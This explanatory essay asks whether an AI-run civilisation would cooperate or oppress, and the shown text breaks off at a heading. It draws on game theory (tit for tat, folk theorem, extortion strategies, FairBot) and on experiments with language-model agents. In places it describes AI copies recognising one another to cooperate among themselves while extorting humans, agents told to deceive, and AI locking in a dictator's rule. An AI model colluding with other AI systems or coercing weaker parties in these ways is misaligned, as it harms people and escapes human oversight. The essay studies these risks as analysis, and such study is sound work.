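# Would a machine civilisation guided by AI be cooperative or totalitarian?

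## The question and the terms it uses

A machine civilisation is a society in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, with or without humans. None exists yet, but philosophers, economists and people who build AI already disagree about how one would treat its members. Some hope it would treat them well, because cooperation produces more wealth than conflict or coercion does. Others fear that advanced AI could make an oppressive order permanent. The members of such a society might include digital minds, which run on computers and can be copied, edited, paused or deleted by whoever controls those computers. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility of a state that denies such minds the protections they deserve and uses them in ways that make them suffer.

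The question has become more practical because AI now does a growing part of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. The figure is rough because Claude models did the grading, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate and that AI accounts for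 most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### The hopeful argument in four steps

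The hope that a capable civilisation will cooperate because cooperation benefits it depends on four claims, though it is often presented as a single idea.

1. Cooperation raises output. Cooperation means acting together for a joint gain that each party could not get alone, as when two villages dig an irrigation canal that neither has the hands to dig by itself. For the theory, see *How repeated dealing makes cooperation pay*; for experiments, see *How groups of AI agents behave today*.
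2. The societies that grow most prevail, or planners choose growth. Rich societies may outcompete poor ones. Where a planner has no competitors left, the planner may still want growth, since wealth serves almost any aim. Either way, the cooperative societies have to be the ones that grow. See *Whether free societies outgrow dictatorships* and *Whether AI would let a central authority plan and innovate*.
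3. The cooperation extends to the weak. This step turns cooperation into respect, which means leaving others secure in their lives, property and choices, including those too weak to defend them. A government respects a smallholder if it leaves her field alone when she refuses to sell, though it could easily seize the land. See *When the strong gain more by trading than by taking*, *When forced labour produces more than free labour* and *Why rulers have needed their people, and how AI changes that*.
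4. The result lasts. See *What has ended oppressive regimes, and what AI would remove* and *Whether competition between civilisations would remove oppression*.

*Superintelligence 17*, a discussion guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen making a point close to the opening of this argument. Cowen expects smart machines to keep complementing human work, though they will change whose work they complement. He expects people who are good at working with the machines to become very rich and employ others, so "the gains from trade are always there". He concludes only that an optimistic scenario is always available if total output rises. The hopeful argument also needs that scenario to happen, to include people with little to offer, and to last.

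The conclusion depends on all four steps, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each step had, for example, an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The other 59 per cent would not be the probability of tyranny, because a machine civilisation might treat its members well for reasons unconnected with growth. For instance, its builders might have given its AI systems that aim, and the aim might have survived.

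### One power or many

In a totalitarian order, the ruling authority tries to control all of life and tolerates no independent power. According to 80,000 Hours, what distinguishes such regimes is the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population, which they maintain with mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia in this way for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. Authoritarian rule mainly controls politics. Spain in the later decades of Francisco Franco's dictatorship had no legal opposition parties, yet private firms and the Catholic Church kept considerable freedom to run their own affairs. A machine civilisation could likewise shut nearly everyone out of politics and still leave much of daily life alone, which would be a smaller loss than totalitarian rule.

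The number of ruling powers is a separate matter from how they rule. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

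Bostrom uses the word "agency" very broadly. He counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, along with a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A singleton need not be an organisation. If all advanced cultures converged on the same basic values, the cultures and their shared values would make up a singleton. A singleton also need not interfere much. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, almost unnoticed, while its inhabitants pursued quite different goals.

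A multipolar world, such as the present system of states, has several independent powers, none of them able to rule the rest. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend is a weak basis for a forecast, as he partly grants. He calls the matter an open question and notes that cryptography, for example, could make centralised control harder. *Superintelligence 17* describes the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that a multipolar outcome is more likely.

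Crossing the number of powers with the way they treat the weak gives four outcomes.

| | Respectful | Oppressive |
|---|---|---|
| One power | A democratic world republic that protects minorities and lets its regions differ | A world dictatorship, under a person or an AI system |
| Many powers | Independent states or AI systems that trade with one another and leave the weak secure | Several empires at peace with one another, each holding down a subject population |

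The case for a singleton is that it can solve problems that rival powers cannot. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a race to colonise space that burns up the resources the racers want, and evolutionary pressure towards forms of life that nobody would have chosen. A singleton could redirect that pressure by changing which forms of life have an advantage. The case against is that a bad singleton does harm everywhere at once. When one state among many goes wrong, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions filter in, and its subjects can see that others live better. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures. A good one might keep a variety of societies alive within itself as insurance, but the definition doesn't require this.

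A world with many powers does not guarantee respect either, even without conquest. *Superintelligence 17* summarises a scenario from Bostrom's book in which cheap machine substitutes for human labour arrive quickly, in a world with light regulation and strong property rights. Wages fall to about the price of the substitute. If a machine does an hour's work for ten cents, no employer has reason to pay a person more. Owners of capital receive all the income, which is very large. Everyone's property is safe and every trade is voluntary, but people who own nothing may earn too little to live on without charity or redistribution. This world does not meet the definition of respect used here, because the weak are not secure in their lives, though it would meet a narrower definition that required only freedom from theft and violence.

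Each of the four outcomes also raises the question of how long it would last. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions persist for a very long time because little can change them. The standard example is hypothetical "stable totalitarianism", which 80,000 Hours describes as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever, perhaps because an AI system goes on enforcing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of this below 1 per cent, based on a calculation it calls highly simplified. A regime would have to arise, dominate much or all of the world, and then entrench itself, and none has come close to doing all three.

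Lock-in can also preserve good arrangements. Bostrom's remark that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" applies to the world republic as much as to the dictatorship, although the technologies he names as the means, surveillance and mind control, are hard to reconcile with a republic. The last step of the hopeful argument is also a prediction of lock-in, or something near it. Anyone who hopes that a decent machine civilisation will last has to explain what would keep it stable, and why the same thing would not keep an oppressive one equally stable.

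### Cooperation without respect

The terms "cooperative" and "totalitarian" can overlap, because people can work together closely in order to dominate others. The Dutch East India Company began in 1602 as a merger of rival trading companies. Their merchants pooled ships and capital, and investors trusted the company with their savings. In 1621 its forces conquered the Banda Islands, the source of the world's nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. Enslaved workers then tended the groves. The merchants and investors were fully cooperating with one another, since no single trader could have financed the fleet, but their agreement excluded the Bandanese.

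Bostrom imagines something similar across a whole world, a singleton that consists only of a self-enforcing moral code. Its followers favour one another, so once enough agents have joined, it is in the interest of the rest to join too. The code would produce a great deal of cooperation, but it would protect those unable to follow it, or with nothing to offer its followers, only if one of its rules required this. 80,000 Hours observes that institutions strong enough to monitor and enforce global agreements would concentrate power, and that a totalitarian group could capture them.

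The prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of why cooperation is difficult, helps to show where the outsiders are overlooked. It is named after a story in which police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each has an incentive to betray the other. In the general version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. To defect is to pursue a private advantage at the other's expense. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

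| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so two players who each reason correctly about their own payoff get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any four payoffs in the same order give this result. These payoffs also meet a second condition, that twice 3 is more than 5 plus 0. Without it, two players who met many times could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

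Suppose the players are two firms, the only sellers of some good, and the payoffs are their profits. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting. If both keep the price high, they have formed a cartel, and their joint profit rises from 2 to 6. In the model's terms they have escaped the dilemma, but the table leaves out the buyers. Suppose the buyers are 7 worse off in total than they would be if both firms undercut. The firms gain 4, so everyone taken together is 3 worse off. The 7 is invented, but in the textbook case the buyers do lose more than the sellers gain, because a cartel keeps its price up by selling less, and some people go without a good that they valued at more than it cost to make.

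This is a problem for the first step of the hopeful argument as well as the third. When people gain by cooperating, output rises only if they produce more together. If they take the gain from outsiders, closer cooperation can leave a society poorer.

Cartels can form even with the same payoffs because firms set prices repeatedly. In a single round, a firm whose partner keeps the price up would earn 5 by undercutting and only 3 by keeping its word, and nothing deters it from undercutting. But when firms set their prices again the next month, each can respond to a cut by lowering its own price.

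## How repeated dealing makes cooperation pay

The more a firm cares about later months, the more the threat of a price cut deters it. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is the value of a gain in the next round as a fraction of the same gain now. A firm with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between 90 today and 100 in a month. The discount factor also includes the chance that the dealings will end, so a perfectly patient firm that sees a 10 per cent risk each month of its rival closing down should use 0.9 too.

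### The condition for cooperation

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Suppose both players follow a simple and very harsh rule: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Let δ be the discount factor. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth

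R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and this rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who defects gains an extra 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the cartel collapses.

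The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone. For the same reason, two players who start out defecting can keep defecting forever, however patient they are, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The calculation assumes that the victim notices a betrayal immediately. If a firm can hide its price cuts for k months, it collects T for k rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. To deter a year of secret price cuts, the monthly discount factor has to be at least 0.944. If the players know which round is last, cooperation fails entirely, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Both players therefore defect in it, which leaves them nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*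 restates the standard result that cooperation becomes feasible again when the players cannot tell how long the game will last.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The condition above concerns two players who follow the same rule. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which rules work against a mixture of others. He invited academics to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the 14 entries played one another, copies of themselves and a program that moved at random. Each game had exactly 200 moves, according to the textbook chapter *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the simplest and won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit for tat won again.

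Tit for tat never scores more than its partner in a single game, since it never defects first and answers each defection with only one of its own. It won by getting good joint results with many partners. It was helped by the high chance that each game would continue. In the second tournament, Axelrod announced a 0.00346 chance that each move would be the last, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997, far above the threshold of 0.5.

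Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving program code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had another winner. When they gave each intended move a 1 per cent chance of being flipped, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Tit for tat handles accidents badly because, after one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until another mistake breaks the cycle.

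When Knight and colleagues widened the field to 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that computers had trained for the game. These cooperated closely with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents, which contributed to their success. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. The tournaments therefore support the first step of the hopeful argument fairly well, since the leading strategies cooperate with other capable players, but they give less support to the third step, which concerns the treatment of players who cannot defend themselves.

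### What patience guarantees

Mutual cooperation is only one of the arrangements that patient players can sustain. Suppose B always cooperates, while A defects in six rounds out of every ten and cooperates in the other four. A averages 4.2 per round and B averages 1.2. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. A sufficiently patient B will accept this arrangement, because 1.2 is more than the 1 per round it would get from mutual defection.

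The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any set of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on it, with no player gaining by departing alone. With more than two players, the proof also requires, roughly, that their interests do not coincide too closely.

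*ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8* (Xu, 2025) defines a player's personal minimum as the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Being patient does not raise this minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. In other games it depends on what the others can do. A peasant who can leave for unclaimed land is sure of whatever that land yields. A digital mind running on someone else's computer can't leave in this way, so its minimum may be deletion or something worse.

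*Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) points out that holding someone down to the minimum can also hurt the punishers, who then need a reason to go through with it. One solution is to punish anyone who fails to punish. This can sustain a fair order, in which neighbours shun a shopkeeper who keeps trading with a known thief, or a tyranny, in which a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd expects to be shot.

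### Two strong players and a weak one

Unlike the buyers in the cartel example, the victim in the next example can respond. The numbers are again invented. C is a farmer who grows 8 units of grain a year. A and B are armed neighbours. If they collect a levy together, they take 6 and split it equally. Either can cheat by collecting early and keeping everything, though one collector alone finds only 5. If both try this, they mostly obstruct each other and get 1 each. C can always abandon the field and live on poor land that yields 1.

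| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share the levy | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A cheats B | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B each collect for themselves | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As long as C stays, A and B are playing the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and they can sustain the levy whenever their discount factor is at least 0.5. C gets 2 by staying and only 1 by leaving. Nobody gains by changing course alone, so the arrangement is stable, and it becomes more secure as A and B grow more patient. As with the cartel, the partners' extra 4 comes entirely from the outsider.

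C has two possible answers. One is to stop farming until the neighbours accept a smaller levy, which costs C 1 unit a year and costs each of them 3. This could work, but only while they need C's grain. The other is to break up the partnership. C could pay A 2.5 a year to stop cooperating with B, which would leave A and C with 3.5 each and B with 1. B might then offer A a larger share of a renewed levy, and the bidding could go on. A weak party can do quite well out of rivalry between strong ones, provided that they keep the promises they make to it. (On trade between unequal parties, see *When the strong gain more by trading than by taking*.)

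### Extortion and generosity

In the folk theorem's unequal outcomes, both players follow a pattern they somehow share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a single player can impose an unequal division. The player needs to remember only the previous round, and the strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each thing that could have happened in it. In one of their examples, the extortioner cooperates as follows:

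- with probability 11/13 after both cooperated;
- with probability 1/2 after she cooperated and her opponent defected;
- with probability 7/26 after she defected and her opponent cooperated;
- never after both defected.

In the long run, whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the opponent's. If the opponent cares only about his own score, his best reply is to cooperate every time. He then averages about 1.91 and she averages about 3.73. Mutual cooperation would give him 3, but she doesn't always cooperate. She can choose a factor higher than three, but as it rises, his score falls towards 1 and he has less reason to cooperate.

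An opponent who realises that the extortioner could change her strategy can also refuse to cooperate until she settles for less, although this lowers his own score. The game then resembles an ultimatum, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with little. Refusal is useless if the extortioner has fixed her strategy and stopped watching the game. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which human subjects faced something like this. When the games were long and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program scored more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them.

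Extortion does much worse when successful strategies spread. Two extortioners who meet end up defecting for ever, so extortion earns less as it becomes more common. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied populations in which players tend to copy others who score more, and new strategies occasionally appear. The strategies that won were ones they call generous. A generous player cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors mildly, accepting a larger loss than the defector suffers. But to resist replacement in a large population, a generous strategy of the kind they analysed must lower its opponent's score by at least about half as much as it lowers its own. In their simulations, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these strategies as chance would predict.

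This is the best formal support for the idea that selection, in which whatever spreads or survives best becomes common, favours decency. It depends on three conditions that a machine civilisation might not meet.

Cooperation does well under repeated dealing only when the population is large. In very small populations, extortion and defection do well because a player can improve its relative standing almost as much by hurting a rival as by helping itself. A world run by a few huge AI systems might be more like a small population than a large one.

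The players must also belong to one population, so that an extortioner's descendants meet other extortioners. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortion has significantly better prospects when the two sides come from separate populations. Their biological example is a host species that enslaves the organisms living inside it. AI systems and humans would be separate populations, because an AI system that extorts humans need never be in the human position.

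Finally, players must be unable to recognise their own kind. *The Art of War*, a study of strategies with longer memories, reports that strategies of Press and Dyson's type can succeed if they identify their opponents and adjust. Copies of one AI system might recognise each other easily. They could then cooperate among themselves and extort everyone else, which would remove the main penalty for extortion.

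### What changes when the players are AI systems

AI systems do not age, and one that expects to operate for centuries may have a discount factor very close to 1. This makes cooperation easier to sustain, but also the levy on C and the unequal split between A and B. A longer horizon makes more outcomes stable, but it does not determine whether the players settle on a fair one.

Better memory has a similarly mixed effect. Press and Dyson proved that when the same two players repeat the same game indefinitely, remembering more of its history gives no advantage over an opponent with a short memory. Memory matters more between strangers. If thousands of AI systems share records, one that cheats a single partner can expect all the others to penalise it, and a good reputation becomes valuable even in one-off dealings. But the systems could also use those records to boycott anyone who deals fairly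 with an excluded group.

If players can read each other's code, cooperation can be stable even in a single round. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with IsMeBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two IsMeBots cooperate, and anyone who replaces one with a cheating program gets mutual defection instead. But the arrangement is fragile. If one programmer adds a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, the codes no longer match and both programs defect.

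In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) developed a sturdier approach based on mathematical proof. Their work grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

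1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can establish this from FairBot's code, so the formal system that FairBot uses can prove "if P is provable, then P".
3. Löb's theorem applies to any statement of this kind. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

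FairBot is also safe against a program that always defects. No sound proof system can prove that such a program will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. FairBot can cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own, as long as it can prove that the other program will cooperate. The original argument puts no limit on how long a program may search for a proof, but Critch extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited computing power.

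These results show what is possible in principle for short, transparent programs. Present AI systems are neural networks with billions of numerical settings, and nobody can prove how a large one will behave in every situation. A player would also need to know that the code on display is the code that will run. Even if engineers solved both problems, readable code would help extortioners too. A victim may hope to change an extortioner's mind, but not if the extortioner is a program that can prove it will never relent. People could not offer such proofs in return, because nobody can read their brains as code.

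Copying and merging may remove the need for bargaining. Two identical programs that face the same situation with the same information, and use no randomness, will make the same choice, so neither can exploit the other and they get either 3 each or 1 each. Systems with different aims could merge into one that pursues both. A comment on a talk by Beren Millidge imagines a powerful mind that wants paperclips and a weaker one that wants staples. If the weaker mind has 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the merged mind cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. Both may prefer this to a fight. But under this rule, a party with no bargaining power would get no weight.

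### Does competition breed cooperative values?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave that talk in San Diego in December 2025. He was responding to a fear that the blogger Scott Alexander described in the essay "Meditations on Moloch". The fear is that if vast numbers of AI systems copy themselves and compete for resources, those that devote any resources to kindness or beauty will lose to those that don't, until only the drive to expand is left. Millidge replies that humans also came out of ruthless competition. He argues that groups that work together beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. It also favoured anger, which makes people punish cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideals such as honour and justice. He thinks a society of many AI systems might develop something similar for the same reasons.

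Millidge does not claim that this happens everywhere. He lists conditions for it and asks how AI would affect each.

| Condition | Why it matters | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | One system might outgrow all the rest |
| Gains from working together | Agents with opposite aims have nothing to offer each other | Systems with a single narrow aim would have less to trade than people do |
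| Ways to prevent cheating and deception | Many human values exist to keep cheats in check | Systems that read each other's thoughts might make cheating impossible and such values unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats cannot start afresh | Better memories would strengthen this |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | Systems could exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules such as "do not steal" because they cannot work out every case | A system that could calculate when theft pays would not need the rule |

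The first condition matters most. Millidge observes that an agent can be more powerful than any other and still be weaker than all the others combined, and he expects coalitions to form in that situation. This fits the levy example, where C's best hope was that A and B were rivals. But C was heard only because it had something to pay. Rough equality among the strongest AI systems would protect them from one another, but would not necessarily protect anyone much weaker. One commenter on the talk argues from human history that people developed cooperation among those of similar power, and that their treatment of other species "is not encouraging".

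Millidge's claim that a forgiving version of tit for tat is the optimal strategy for repeated games is less well supported. In the tournaments that Knight and colleagues ran, the best strategy depended on which strategies it faced, and the leaders in the largest tournament seemed to benefit from weak opponents.

Another commenter separates friendship that someone values for its own sake from friendly behaviour that serves some other goal. People drop useful habits quickly when they stop being useful, and a capable AI system could do so faster. Its cooperation would then last exactly as long as the conditions that made it pay. Human friendship is sturdier because evolution built the attachment into people, who often keep it when it no longer benefits them. Whether AI systems will have attachments of this kind depends on how people train them as well as on competition. (For what current systems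 do, see *How groups of AI agents behave today*.)

In a reply that appears to be his, Millidge accepts much of this. He says that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation may be a common outcome that "doesn't have to involve humans".

His argument also implies, as he acknowledges, that cooperation could eliminate the rough equality that made it worthwhile. Empires have stopped growing partly because rulers cannot trust their subordinates. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province risks creating a rival, and the officials who govern it may keep the taxes. An AI ruler could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If coordination becomes this easy, minds may merge into larger ones, as single cells once joined to form animals, and joining may become more attractive than staying apart. Millidge thinks this could end in a singleton,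 and that it would be irreversible.

He sees two reasons this might not be so bad. First, signals take years to reach the nearest stars, so a mind spread between them could hardly think as one, and its distant parts might drift away from its aims. Second, he expects a mind that grows by attracting members to offer values they can share, much as liberal societies grew by letting people with different beliefs work together. That gives some influence to minds the larger mind wants as members, but none to those it can do without or can absorb without their consent.

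## How groups of AI agents behave today

Millidge's argument is about future AI systems, but researchers can already have current ones play the kinds of game described above. In these experiments, each player is an agent run by a language model, a system such as ChatGPT that learned from a vast amount of human text. The agent receives the rules and the history of play, and replies with a move. The results bear on whether agents cooperate with one another, whether they accept or impose a hierarchy, and how they treat outsiders. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one.

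### Cooperation in repeated games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (*CoopEval*, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each agent to maximise its own points, and ran every combination of models three times. In single-round games, the newer models almost always defected, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

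Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that, in theory, let selfish players cooperate. In the table, 0 per cent is the result if everyone defects and 100 per cent if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A new partner each round, whose past moves are visible | 32% |
| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners too | 23% |
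| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between agents | 80% |

The repeated games had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, which is more than enough to sustain full cooperation, yet the agents missed about two-fifths of the possible gain from cooperation. They made even worse use of shared records of reputation, which may in theory deter cheating. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with a newcomer who had no record, and longer records did not help.

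Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. This competition strengthened whichever behaviour the rules already rewarded. In the repeated games, the gain from cooperation rose to 99 per cent of the maximum, because models that defected too often lost users. In the single-round games, it fell from 7 to 2 per cent.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, studied selection among strategies written by models, instead of among the models themselves. Four models from 2025 and 2026 each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, under three styles of instruction. The strategies then competed in populations of 12, where high scorers tended to replace low scorers, with 500 runs per condition. When the three types of strategy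 started in equal numbers, cooperative ones took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction. Neutral strategies, which also mostly cooperated, took over most often in the other two. An earlier study found much the same with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Selection against aggression was weaker when moves sometimes went wrong. If eight of the 12 players start out aggressive, aggression would take over in 67 per cent of runs by chance alone. Without errors, it took over in 12 to 65 per cent of runs, depending on the model and instruction, which is below chance. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, it took over in 52 to 77 per cent, little different from chance.

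The models' ranking also changes between studies. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes tested agents on the donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver loses but cannot repay the giver directly. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in that study, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In his own experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model. The games differ, but a company's place in one ranking is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

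Larger groups may do worse. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for games in which a whole group shares a cost or a resource. When agents copied those who scored better, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and low-scoring. Stewart and Plotkin found that large populations favour generosity, but their players met in pairs, so a player could withhold cooperation from the one who cheated. Withholding it in a group that shares one pool hurts everybody, which may be why selfishness spread.

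### Reading each other's programs

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that players can understand each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can do this. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. With comments and revealing class names removed, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, which is good but far from the certainty of a proof.

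They then had agents run by the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. After each game, the agents could read their opponent's program and rewrite their own. Each pairing went through ten such rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

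In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon stopped writing programs that analysed their opponent's code and relied on simple rules like tit for tat. When the researchers calculated which type of agent would spread, they found that a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, where players moved around a grid and could collect coins at each other's expense, agents that simply maximised their payoff drove out both the honest cooperators and the deceivers. Transparency made cooperation possible in these experiments, as the theory predicts, but did not ensure that it would prevail.

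### Sharing a resource and making laws

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts five copies of a language model in charge of a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. If they take too much, the stock collapses. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource. It also cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

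In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery. Each agent needed seven fish a round and dropped out for good if it ran short with no savings. Each condition had 40 runs, five per model, of up to 12 rounds. With plenty of fish and no laws, 72.5 per cent of groups ended with a working fishery and at least one member, but only 52.5 per cent did so without any agent starving.

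Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. With plenty of fish, the share of groups that finished without starvation rose to 75 per cent. This improvement is uncertain, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, only one group in 40 succeeded with laws, and none did without them.

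The agents often proposed to save the group by expelling members, but rarely agreed to it. Rehm put slightly different versions of one expulsion law to the vote. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters understood that the delayed version would remove someone, since two-thirds of them mentioned the removal when they explained their vote.

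Small additions to the instructions also changed how the agents voted. Under severe scarcity, they voted for their own removal 91 per cent of the time after a note about duty to the community, but only 2.5 per cent of the time after a note about self-interest. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points after a note saying that removal required evidence of wrongdoing and a prior warning, but by only 10 points after a note saying that the expelled agent would die. The agents expressed ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of the ballots whichever note they received, so their stated concern was a poor predictor of their votes.

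A common reserve protected weak members more reliably than lengthy reasoning did. When Rehm gave groups a reserve at the start, 11 of 40 avoided starvation under severe scarcity, and ten of those kept all five members. When Rehm let the agents reason at length, 11 of 40 groups also avoided starvation, but every one of them removed somebody.

### Rulers and subjects

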